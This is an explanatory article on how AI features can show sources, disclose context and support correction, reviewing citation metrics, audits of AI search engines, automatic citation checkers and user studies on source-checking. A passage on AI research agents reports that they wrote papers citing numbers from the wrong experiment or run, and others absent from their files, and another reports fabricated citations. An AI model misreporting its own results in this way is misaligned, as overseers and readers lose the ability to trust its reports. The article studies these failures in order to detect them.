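# What AI features should show users: sources, context and ways to correct errors

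## What do traceability, context disclosure and correction support mean?

Many everyday products now have AI features, such as chat assistants, search summaries and drafted email replies. Their output is often right but sometimes wrong, and the difference may not be visible. Designers can help users tell right answers from wrong ones by showing where an answer came from (traceability) and what information about the user and the task shaped it (context disclosure). They can also give users a way to fix a wrong answer (correction support).

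Suppose someone who has just had knee surgery asks an AI assistant whether their insurance covers physiotherapy. The assistant replies that the plan pays for 20 sessions a year.

With traceability, the figure of 20 comes with a link to the physiotherapy clause in the insurer's plan document. The user reads the clause and finds that the plan pays only if a doctor requests the sessions in advance, a condition the assistant left out.

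With context disclosure, a line under the answer lists what the assistant used besides the question. Here it used the name of a health plan that the user mentioned in a chat last November. The user changed jobs in March and now has a different plan, so the linked clause is from the wrong one. Reading the clause would probably not have exposed the mistake, since the clause is real and the assistant reported its number accurately.

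Correction support lets the user fix the error they found. They can replace the old plan's name in the assistant's stored information and ask again. If they could only type "that's wrong" into the chat, the assistant might correct this answer but use the old plan again next month. If it had already booked the sessions, the user would also need a way to cancel them.

### The three features defined

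Traceability is the ability to follow a claim or action of an AI feature back to the sources, calculations or steps that produced it. A source that agrees with an answer may not have produced it. For example, an assistant could write "20 sessions" from patterns in its training data and then search for a page with the same number. The link would still help the user check the claim, but it would not show where the claim came from. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation or a list of sources reflects what produced the output. Traces also differ in verification cost, which is the time and effort the user needs to check the output. A link to the insurer's home page and a link to the right clause both point to a source, but checking the claim from the home page might take the user half an hour.

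Context disclosure means showing the user which inputs beyond the question, such as memories, files, emails or standing instructions, shaped an output. Memories are information that an AI assistant keeps from earlier chats or connected accounts and uses in later answers. Context disclosure covers what went into one answer to one person, unlike a privacy policy, which describes what a company may collect from all its customers.

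Correction support means giving users a way to reject, edit, undo or contest an output, or to correct the stored information behind it. Contesting differs from the others because it requires another person to act. A user can edit a drafted email alone, but a patient whose insurer has used an AI system to refuse a claim needs someone with the authority to reverse the refusal.

These features differ from the documentation that AI companies write for developers and auditors. The best-known example of that documentation is the model card, which describes how a model performs and where its limits lie. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a playbook for managers from the University of California, Berkeley, compares these needs to those of a building, where occupants need signs and exits, operators need blueprints, and inspectors need compliance reports. In this comparison,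 citations and confidence signals are the signs, and model cards are blueprints. The Berkeley group surveyed 400 end users, developers and policymakers, and only 32% of the end users said they had ever opened a model card. End users ranked citations, privacy information and confidence indicators highest, while developers and policymakers gave more weight to training data and independent audits.

Google funded the playbook, and a survey like this measures what people want, which may differ from what helps them. But the distinction would hold even if everybody read model cards. If a card showed that a model answers 85% of insurance questions correctly, the patient with the bad knee still wouldn't know whether this particular answer was correct.

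### Where the requirements come from

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on human-computer interaction. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) condensed 168 design recommendations from products, articles and scholarly papers into 18 guidelines. Guideline 11 is "Make clear why the system did what it did." Guideline 9 is "Support efficient correction", which they explain as making it easy to "edit, refine, or recover when the AI system is wrong". Two others are relevant to stored information. Guideline 16 calls for telling users how their actions will change the system's later behavior, and Guideline 17 calls for letting users set, for the whole product, what the system monitors and how it behaves.

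None of the 18 guidelines mentions sources or citations. The researchers tested the list on products such as music recommenders, navigation apps and step counters, and a song recommendation has reasons but no source to cite. Guideline 11 therefore calls for an explanation, meaning text or graphics offered as the reason for an output. Explanation overlaps with traceability but is not the same. "We chose this route because it is the fastest" is an explanation, but it gives a user who doubts it no source to check.

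For the test, 49 practitioners each took a feature of a familiar product, from a pool of 20 products, and looked for examples of it following or breaking each guideline. They found 313 examples of features following a guideline and 277 of features breaking one. Guideline 11 had one of the highest counts of violations, and testers seldom judged it irrelevant. One tester wrote about a shopping site, "I have no idea why this is being shown to me." Another complained that a navigation app called its route the best without giving any criteria. Practitioners could therefore imagine a use for explanations in most of these products but often found none. The study did not test whether people make better decisions with products that follow the guidelines.

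Testers also confused some of the guidelines with each other, and people still do. In an early round inside the team, several people counted a change to the settings as a correction, so Amershi and colleagues added the word "global" to Guideline 17 to distinguish the two. The difference matters in the insurance case because fixing one answer is separate from fixing the stored plan. In the main study, participants eight times confused Guideline 11 with Guideline 1, which is about making clear what the system can do. Offering a model card to a user who wants to know why they got a particular answer is much the same mistake.

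Microsoft's *Guideline 9*, a web page that expands on the correction rule, gives the example of a driver who edits part of a recommended route to avoid roadworks. Microsoft also describes a design in which such an edit both corrects the output and serves as feedback, and the product makes clear that it will learn from the edit.

A second set of requirements, from risk management, covers what happens after a user objects. The *AI Risk Management Framework* is a voluntary framework released in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, which is now revising it. Under Measure 3.3, an item in the *Measure* chapter of the accompanying playbook, organizations set up processes for end users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and then use the results in evaluating the system. Suggested actions include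 counting appeals by type and result, measuring how well error reporting works, and finding out how many people know the reporting channel exists. The item also covers people who never used the system themselves, such as the patient with the refused claim.

The framework leaves much open, and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that its actions are not a checklist. Some organizations have turned it into firmer rules. The State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026), an attachment to the state's AI use policy, requires the person responsible for an AI system to be able to say that if someone flags an output as wrong, "a human will actually see it", and that repeated problems will change the system. For higher-risk uses, the user must be able to take the issue to a human for review. Several laws now impose similar duties.

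Company design guides bring the two lines together. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, part of the company's current design system, includes a scoring sheet that reviewers use before release to give a product 0 to 3 points per criterion. A product earns full marks for verification when users can easily check both the sources and the accuracy of an output, with each source linked to the place where it appears in the page or document. It earns full marks for control when users can easily stop, edit, delete, revert and make the system forget. The guide also calls for showing users what an agent (an AI system that takes actions on its own) saves to memory and how it will use it. This does not go as far as showing, next to an answer, which saved item shaped it.

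On the sheet, a product that scores 0 or 1 for overreliance fails automatically, whatever its total. The overreliance criteria describe the interface: whether a disclaimer appears, whether the sources are visible and complete, and whether the user can monitor an agent's actions. A reviewer could award all three points without watching anyone use the product, but finding out whether the design reduces overreliance requires studying users' behavior.

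### Measuring whether a feature works

A company that adds source links to its assistant's answers can measure whether users like or trust the answers more, whether they catch more of the errors, and whether their final decisions improve. The first is easiest to measure because a questionnaire is enough, but it is weak evidence of the other two.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude that people report, while reliance is acting on an AI's output, which experimenters observe. Either can occur without the other. One person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and another may distrust a system but use it anyway because they have no alternative.

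Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's correct outputs and rejecting its incorrect ones. Accepting an incorrect output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. For a yes/no question, these combine into a simple formula, where *a* is the AI's accuracy:

final accuracy = *a* × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong answers overridden)

The first term counts the questions that the AI got right and the user did not override, and the second counts those that the AI got wrong and the user overrode. The formula works because a yes/no question has only two answers, so overriding a wrong answer gives the right one. With an open question, such as how many sessions a plan covers, a user can replace a wrong number with another wrong number.

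Suppose a new display makes answers look more convincing. Users now accept 98% of the correct answers, up from 95%, and override 12% of the wrong ones, down from 20%. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions.

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 760 → 784 | 475 → 490 |
| Wrong answers overridden | 40 → 24 | 100 → 60 |
| Final accuracy | 80% → 80.8% | 57.5% → 55% |

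Users behave the same way in both columns, but the display helps a little with the better AI and does harm with the worse one. It breaks even at an AI accuracy of 8/11, or about 73%, because it gains 3 percentage points on correct answers and loses 8 on wrong ones. A company that tests the display on easy questions could therefore see an improvement, release the display, and make decisions worse wherever users ask harder questions.

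In both columns, users also became worse at catching errors. Final accuracy can rise while error detection falls, so readers can infer little about one from the other. In the left column, before the change, users corrected 40 of the AI's wrong answers but replaced 40 of its correct answers with wrong ones, so their final accuracy was 80%, the same as the AI's alone.

Final accuracy also counts every mistake equally. A false "yes, your plan covers it" may leave the patient with a large bill, and a false "no" may lead them to skip treatment they need. A company that cares more about one of these errors has to count them separately.

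Even the acceptance rates can mislead. A user who accepts a correct answer may have judged it well or may already have had the same answer in mind. To separate these cases, 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. This makes it possible to calculate two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. This procedure is less realistic, since few people write down their own answer before they ask an assistant.

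Researchers have not agreed on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported overreliance, but only 8 reported underreliance. Leaving out underreliance is a particular problem when testing warnings and disclaimers. A warning that makes people reject more AI output, whether right or wrong, will reduce overreliance and appear to succeed if underreliance isn't reported.

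The people in these experiments also differ from the patient with the bad knee. In 20 of the 22, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, often working on tasks outside their expertise, and 7 experiments used a simulated AI. A crowd worker who accepts a wrong answer about a stranger's insurance plan won't have to pay the resulting bill, so they may check less carefully than someone who would.

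## How does an AI answer get its citations, and how often do they fail?

How the link to the physiotherapy clause got into the assistant's answer affects which errors are likely. Software may have found the clause before the model wrote anything, the model may have written the citation itself as part of the sentence, or a separate program may have looked for a matching source after the model finished.

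### Attaching a source to a claim

AI search engines generally retrieve documents first and then write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits its documents into short chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software embeds it too and picks the closest chunks, often adding some that share exact words with the question. It then passes the question and the best chunks to the model, which writes the answer.

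The cited pages should then be real, as long as their addresses come from the search rather than the model. But the model can still write things that the pages don't contain, since it also draws on its training data. The chunks can also leave out important context. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) presents a citation checker that searches in chunks of 512 characters, or about 80 words. A chunk of that size could include the 20-session limit but omit the condition that a doctor must request the sessions.

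A model can also produce citations the way it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next. If its prompt contains numbered documents, it writes a document's number after a sentence, but it may pick the wrong one. If it has no documents, it writes an author, title and journal that fit the patterns in its training data, and the work may not exist. Haan cites a finding that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, fabricated 39% of its citations when it had no internet access. In many products, software finds the pages and the model decides which one to cite where.

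The remaining method adds citations to the finished text. A program splits the answer into claims, searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble each claim, and attaches the best match. This works on text written by any model or person. However, the source it finds may support the claim without having influenced the answer.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) tested how well some of these methods find the right passage. It used 500 questions from each of five collections, including scientific papers, contracts and Wikipedia articles, with each question about a different document. A citation passed if the model gave the same answer from the cited sentences alone as it had from the full document.

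When a model named the sentences behind its answer, 53% to 74% of its citations passed, depending on the model. When the program instead picked the 10% of the document most similar to the question, 49% to 78% passed, depending on the collection. When it picked only the most similar 1%, 9% to 23% passed. The models in this test, such as GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones may name their sentences more reliably.

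### A page or a passage

Most citations people see on the web lead to a whole page, and the user has to find the relevant part, which can take a long time. Lin and colleagues work with journalists who are building a database of police use of force in California. In one case, a model processed a 35-page file and returned an officer's name. To be sure of an answer, the journalists often read the whole file, and the project has more than 3,500 cases to get through. An engineer on the project wrote a keyword search that made the review seven times faster, but it missed some relevant passages and flagged many irrelevant ones.

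A link to the exact passage is much easier to check, but it can hide context the reader needs. If the plan document gives the 20-session limit in one paragraph and the referral rule in the next, quoting only the first would make the assistant's answer look complete even if it left out the referral rule. A link that opens the full document with the passage highlighted avoids most of this problem, because the reader can see what comes before and after.

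Lin and colleagues built a system called BLIP to find such passages. It looks for a passage that is enough to make the model give the same answer again, and that contains no sentence it could do without. BLIP works in two stages:

1. It divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by their relevance to the question and answer. It then gives the model the top block, the top two, and so on, until the original answer comes back. If the passage seems likely to be long, it can start from the whole document and discard the less relevant half at each step.
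2. It deletes sentences from the remaining text, first one, then two, then four at a time, and keeps each deletion that leaves the answer unchanged. It stops when removing any single sentence would change the answer.

The resulting passages averaged 3% to 11% of the document across the five collections. Finding one took 4 to 10 seconds and cost slightly more than answering the question. By comparison, deleting sentences one at a time from the full text took over two hours for a typical scientific paper.

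BLIP returns only passages that pass the repeat-the-question test, but a passage can pass without justifying the answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about the average of the numbers 1 to 5, where a passage containing only the number 3 produces the right answer. And if the model has misread the document, BLIP will return a passage that the model misreads in the same way.

They also ran a study in which eight people judged answers about a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial document. Each answer came with BLIP's passage, passages from a similarity search, or no passage. On average, participants rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for those from the similarity search. They thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the similarity search.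 Without a passage, participants typically tried two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches.

One complaint was about a passage that listed an officer under "Use of force details" without making clear whether he had used force. Eight people is a very small sample, and the study measured how useful they found the passages, not whether they caught more wrong answers.

### Citation recall and precision

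*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that later researchers have widely used. Citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

In practice they counted each sentence as one claim. They expected a source for every sentence about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", since what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. A sentence had full support if a reader would agree with it when it began "According to the cited pages". If two sources each supported part of a sentence and together supported all of it, both counted towards precision.

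Here is an invented answer about the insurance plan, with four sentences and five citations.

| Sentence | Sources cited | What the sources contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan pays for 20 physiotherapy sessions a year. | A | The 20-session limit | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| You pay $15 a session and can claim in the app. | B, C | B gives the fee, C explains claims in the app | Yes | 2 of 2 |
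| The clinic must be in the insurer's network. | A, D | Nothing about networks | No | 0 of 2 |
| Most patients need about 12 sessions after knee surgery. | None | | No | |

citation recall = 2 supported sentences / 4 sentences = 50%

citation precision = 3 supporting citations / 5 citations = 60%

A company could improve either figure without making the answer any better. If the assistant dropped both citations from the third sentence, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%. Liu and colleagues point out that an assistant could also cite every page on the internet after every sentence, which would give high recall and very low precision. They therefore combine the two in a score called F1:

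F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the answer above, F1 is about 55%.

Citation recall and precision don't measure whether the answer is true. If all four sentences had perfect citations to the plan the user left in March, both would be 100% and the answer would still be wrong.

### How citations go wrong

An uncited claim lowers recall and leaves precision unchanged, while a bad citation usually lowers both. The scores don't otherwise show what went wrong, and some failures are much harder to notice than others.

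| Failure | Example | What the user finds on opening the link |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A link to a plan document that never existed | An error page |
| Real source that does not say it | A link to the insurer's dental page | Nothing about physiotherapy |
| Dropped qualification | "20 sessions", without the doctor's request | The number, with a condition nearby |
| Number from the wrong place | "20 sessions", which is the limit for acupuncture | The number, in another row of the table |
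| No citation | "Most patients need about 12 sessions" | There is no link |

Anyone who clicks on an invented source will discover the problem, but few people click through. In a 2026 Reuters Institute survey, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

When an answer cites a real source that doesn't support its claim, users have to do some reading to notice. Liu and colleagues give the example of an answer claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope took "the first direct image of an exoplanet". The answer cites a NASA page, but that page is about researchers using the telescope to confirm that an exoplanet exists. A user who skims the page will see that it mentions the telescope and an exoplanet, and may well accept the citation.

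Haan's example of a dropped qualification is a claim that exercise "guarantees" a 50% reduction in heart disease risk. The source puts the reduction at up to 50% in some studies and adds that results vary. Whether such a source supports the claim depends on how strict the reader is. A yes-or-no measure like citation recall can't record partial support, so two audits could score the same answer differently.

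A number taken from the wrong place may be the hardest error to notice, because a user who checks the source will find that exact number there. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in a paper that an AI system wrote about its own experiments. The AI's paper reported a multiplier of 1.57 for the extra operations that a quantum computing method needed. In the system's files, 1.57 was the time in seconds that one step took.

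Human authors make these mistakes too. Haan cites an analysis of prestigious science journals in which an average of 25% of citations misrepresented their source in some way. The error rates of AI assistants should probably be compared with that figure rather than with zero.

### What audits have found

Liu and colleagues tested the AI search engines Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. They asked each one 1,450 questions, taken from past Google searches, new Reddit posts, an Oxford entrance exam and other sources, and 34 people judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The team left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither gave in-line citations at the time.

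The judges also rated how helpful each answer seemed, and the search engines with higher ratings tended to have lower citation precision (a correlation of −0.96). Liu and colleagues suspect that some of the engines copied text from the cited pages, which matches the source but often doesn't answer the question well. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, but a company that chose among these four by asking users which answers they liked would probably have picked one with poor citations.

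In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published another audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions. Journalists reviewed 2,709 answers in 14 languages. They did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW (2025), a German broadcaster that took part.

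The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. This category covers claims that the cited source does not support, answers with no sources, and attributions that are wrong or impossible to check. Sourcing was the most common problem, ahead of accuracy at 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The average for the other three assistants was about 18%.

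In one answer, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a satirical Radio France program, but the link led to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also all produced plausible links to pages that did not exist, according to *European Broadcasting Union*, a heise online news report on the audit.

The 31% can't be compared directly with the 2023 figures to show that citations had improved. Liu and colleagues scored sentences, whereas the EBU's journalists scored whole answers and counted only problems they considered significant. The choice of unit alone makes a large difference. If each sentence had a 97% chance of proper support and errors were independent, 26% of ten-sentence answers would contain at least one unsupported sentence. The EBU also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material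 where possible, which is unusual.

In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the new one. These problems include inaccuracy and missing context as well as poor sourcing. The EBU does not appear to have repeated the audit in 2026, so it is unclear how newer models would do.

### Automatic citation checkers

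The audits needed journalists or trained judges, who can't read every answer a company's AI gives, but the company can run a program that compares each claim with its source. Haan's *SemanticCite* does this for scientific papers. It searches the full text of the cited paper, since abstracts often leave out caveats, and then uses a language model to label the claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. It also shows the passages used to choose the label. The "partially supported" label is meant for claims that leave out a qualification, which the author can fix by adding the missing condition and keeping the source. Haan reports that small models trained for the task did about as well as large commercial ones, which would make it cheaper to check every citation.

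A program can search the source for a number in an answer, but a match doesn't show that the number refers to the same thing in both. A program that searched the plan document for "20" would accept the physiotherapy answer even if 20 appeared there only as the limit for acupuncture.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often this happens in papers by AI research agents, which run experiments and write up the results. Two annotators compared numbers from 18 agents' submissions with the result files the agents saved. After excluding settings and other numbers that weren't results, they had 211 claims, 53 of which the files did not support. In 47 of those cases, the number was in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. For example, a standard deviation was reported as an average, or an older method's result as the new method's. The other 6 numbers were not in the files.

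Searching for the number therefore caught almost nothing. It approved 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims, depending on the sample.

Their better checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the label of each matching entry in the files. It scores the overlap as follows:

score = shared words / √(words in the claim × different words in the claim and label combined)

If the claim has 8 content words, the label has 4 and they share 3, the two together contain 9 different words. The score is 3/√(8 × 9), or about 0.35, which is above the checker's minimum of 0.12. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers that are deliberately wrong. It approves the claim only if the original number scores higher than all of them, which guards against chance matches.

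In one paper, the value 0.8749 for a "half-chain entropy" matched an entry labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", and the checker approved it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not approve it. The annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong place.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the written guide and matching entries that the annotators had seen. The table shows how the three methods did on the 211 claims.

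| Method | Supported claims approved | Unsupported claims approved |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere | 100% | 94% |
| Language model | 95% | 36% |
| Word-matching checker | 49% | 13% |

The checker was right about 78 of the 85 claims it approved (92%). But it missed many supported claims, and the table understates the share it missed because the sample deliberately included extra claims that the checker had approved. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that it approves only about a third of supported claims. They suggest using the two better methods together. Among the claims not used for tuning, both methods approved 52, and the annotators found support for 51 of those.

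An AI feature that used such a checker could accurately label the claims that the checker did not approve as "not verified," and a person could then look at them. In the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues held back for the final test, an estimated 57% of these claims were supported. If an interface marked them all as errors, most of the marks would be wrong, and users who believed them would reject correct answers.

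The checker also relies on orderly result files, in which most numbers have a label, and an insurer's plan document may be much messier. It skips whole numbers because most of them are counts or years, so it would not have checked the figure of 20 sessions.

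## Do people check the sources, and does checking help?

If an automatic checker skips the figure of 20 sessions, the patient has to open the link and check the figure against the clause. Records of how people use real websites suggest that most patients wouldn't do this.

### How often people open a cited source

Since 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above many of its search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied 900 US adults who let the Pew Research Center record their browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to those results pages.

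The true figure is probably somewhat higher, though even three times as many clicks would be very few. The researchers counted only the first three links, and only when the cited page was the next one the person opened. They also collected the overviews in April, weeks after some of the searches, and Google could have changed the links by then. Many searches hardly need a check anyway, since someone who looks up an actor's age may not mind if it is off by a year.

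People who saw an overview were also less likely to click on an ordinary search result, doing so in 8% of visits compared with 15% when there was no overview. They were more likely to stop browsing (26% compared with 16%). These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the length and form of the search. But overviews may appear more often for questions that a sentence or two can answer, in which case people would have clicked less anyway.

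Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen ran an experiment in early 2026, which they describe in an article for ProMarket. Over 1,000 people installed a browser extension that randomly either left Google's pages unchanged or removed the AI Overviews. When an overview appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8%, and searches without a click rose by 34.5%. Clicks on sponsored results stayed flat, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. So the summaries keep people from visiting other pages, but these figures don't show how many people open the sources a summary cites.

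Users of Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant, rarely follow its links to papers. Asta answers scientific questions with a report, and clicking on a citation opens a card with an excerpt from the paper and a link to it. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs from February to August 2025 and had a language model rate the quality of the reports. Users followed a link to a paper from 5.5% of the good reports and 3.8% of the poor ones.

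The poor reports did not draw more clicks, which suggests that people don't click mainly because they doubt an answer. Haddad and colleagues treat a click as a sign of satisfaction, because users who click are more likely to come back. A researcher may open a paper because it looks useful and never compare it with the report. Other users may need only the excerpt on the card. Clicks on the citations themselves rose by 27% between a user's first question and their fourth. People may learn to use the cards with practice, or those who stay to ask a fourth question may be more careful than those who leave earlier.

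In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the students to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but gave no instructions about references. The students' rates of hovering over and clicking on references were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even when they used Qwen, whose references the researchers had scored lowest for accuracy. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

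The study included only twelve students from one university, too few to rank the chatbots. The researchers examined the products in July 2025, so the designs may have changed since then. Mouse tracking also can't detect when someone reads a source's name without pointing at it. Above all, clicks and satisfaction scores don't show whether the students judged the answers correctly.

### An experiment with links and explanations

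In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured whether people ended up with the right answer. In August 2024 they recruited 308 US adults through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. They registered their design and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" With each question they saw an answer from "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype AI system. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four, but the researchers did not tell participants how often it was right. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants saw each format once with a right answer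 and once with a wrong one. They could open the links but were asked not to search the web otherwise.

The researchers prepared all the answers beforehand. To get an explanation, they asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even if it was wrong, and kept its one-paragraph reply. They asked Perplexity the same question and kept three of the sources it returned.

The table shows how often participants gave the right final answer.

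| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links alone raised people's accuracy by about 6 percentage points when Theta was right and 10 when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues do not report the 6-point gain as statistically significant, but they do report that the effect of links on agreement differed significantly depending on whether Theta was right.

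Participants preferred answers that came with both an explanation and links. When Theta was wrong, they rated how well it justified its answer at 5.44 out of 7 with both, compared with 3.90 with links alone. Yet they were right more often with links alone. They were also less likely to want to ask Theta a follow-up question when they had both (26% compared with 47%), so the explanation seems to have satisfied some people who should have kept asking.

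Links made people more confident even when they were mistaken. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although more than two thirds of the participants who saw the links still got the question wrong.

### Who clicked, and what happened when they did

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had them, and the remaining 74 did so on one to three of those questions. Clicking therefore seems to depend a lot on the person. It depended very little on whether the answer was right. With links alone, participants clicked a link for 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones.

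When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open any. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. People spent about two minutes on a question when they clicked and one minute when they didn't.

These differences don't show how much clicking helped. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned which answers had links, but participants chose whether to open them. People who click may be more careful readers, or they may already suspect that something is wrong. Those who clicked also thought Theta's answers were less well justified. Either the sources lowered their opinion, or they clicked because their opinion was already low. A researcher could separate these explanations by requiring a random half of the participants to open a source.

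Some of the links' effect may not have come from reading the sources. In comments, 29 participants said they had rejected an answer from Theta because it had no sources, and others said that links made an answer more credible. That could explain part of the gain on right answers. But 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with what they read in the sources.

Even when people opened a source for a wrong answer, they still got the question wrong 63% of the time. Some may have looked at only one of the three links and given up before finding the relevant sentence. How the researchers got the links may also have mattered, because they had asked Perplexity to justify the wrong answer. The pages it returned were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate, but some may not have clearly contradicted Theta.

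Audits of AI search engines have found that links in actual products are often worse than these. Kim and colleagues expect that broken or irrelevant links wouldn't help and could do harm by making a wrong answer look well supported.

Checking worked better in a smaller, earlier study by the same researchers, in which 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call. One question was about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until they checked the sources and saw the mistake. Participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

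The people in the video calls also clicked much more often than those in the online experiment. The table compares click rates across the studies.

| Study | What counts as a click | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues, Google | Opening one of the first three cited links right after a search with an overview | About 1% |
| Haddad and colleagues, Asta | Opening a paper from a report | 3.8% to 5.5% |
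| Ouyang and Narechania, nine chatbots | Clicking on a reference, for the chatbot with the highest rate | About 12% |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Opening at least one link when an answer had links | 25.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, video calls | Checking sources when ChatGPT gave them | 63.8% |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the products and the ways of counting differ. But people checked least when they were using the products for their own purposes and most when a researcher was watching. A company that tests source links by watching people use them will probably overestimate how many customers open them. Asking users will probably produce an overestimate too. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links, in a UK survey that Ipsos ran for a publishers'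 association.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. Users could notice these contradictions without opening a source. For example, Theta's wrong answer to the Brazil question stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at only about half.

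Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when ChatGPT's explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally in ChatGPT's replies to three of the questions, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

Almost 70% of participants still agreed with Theta after reading an explanation that contradicted its answer. Comparing 213 million with two thirds of 430 million takes some mental arithmetic, which a person who is skimming won't do. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions for the user, though they did not test this.

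### When are links better than explanations?

Theta was right only half the time, and most AI products do much better than that on simple factual questions. The formula for final accuracy gives a rough idea of what would happen with a better AI. In this experiment, the share of correct answers accepted is the "Theta right" column, and the share of wrong answers overridden is the "Theta wrong" column. With links alone and an AI that is right 90% of the time, for example:

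final accuracy = 0.9 × 73.4% + 0.1 × 31.8% = 69.2%

The next table does the same for each design. Only the 50% column reflects conditions that Kim and colleagues tested, and the other columns are projections from their figures.

| Design | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.5% | 55.9% | 62.7% |
| Explanation only | 47.7% | 63.0% | 72.1% |
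| Links only | 52.6% | 63.0% | 69.2% |
| Both | 51.5% | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| Accepting every answer | 50% | 75% | 90% |

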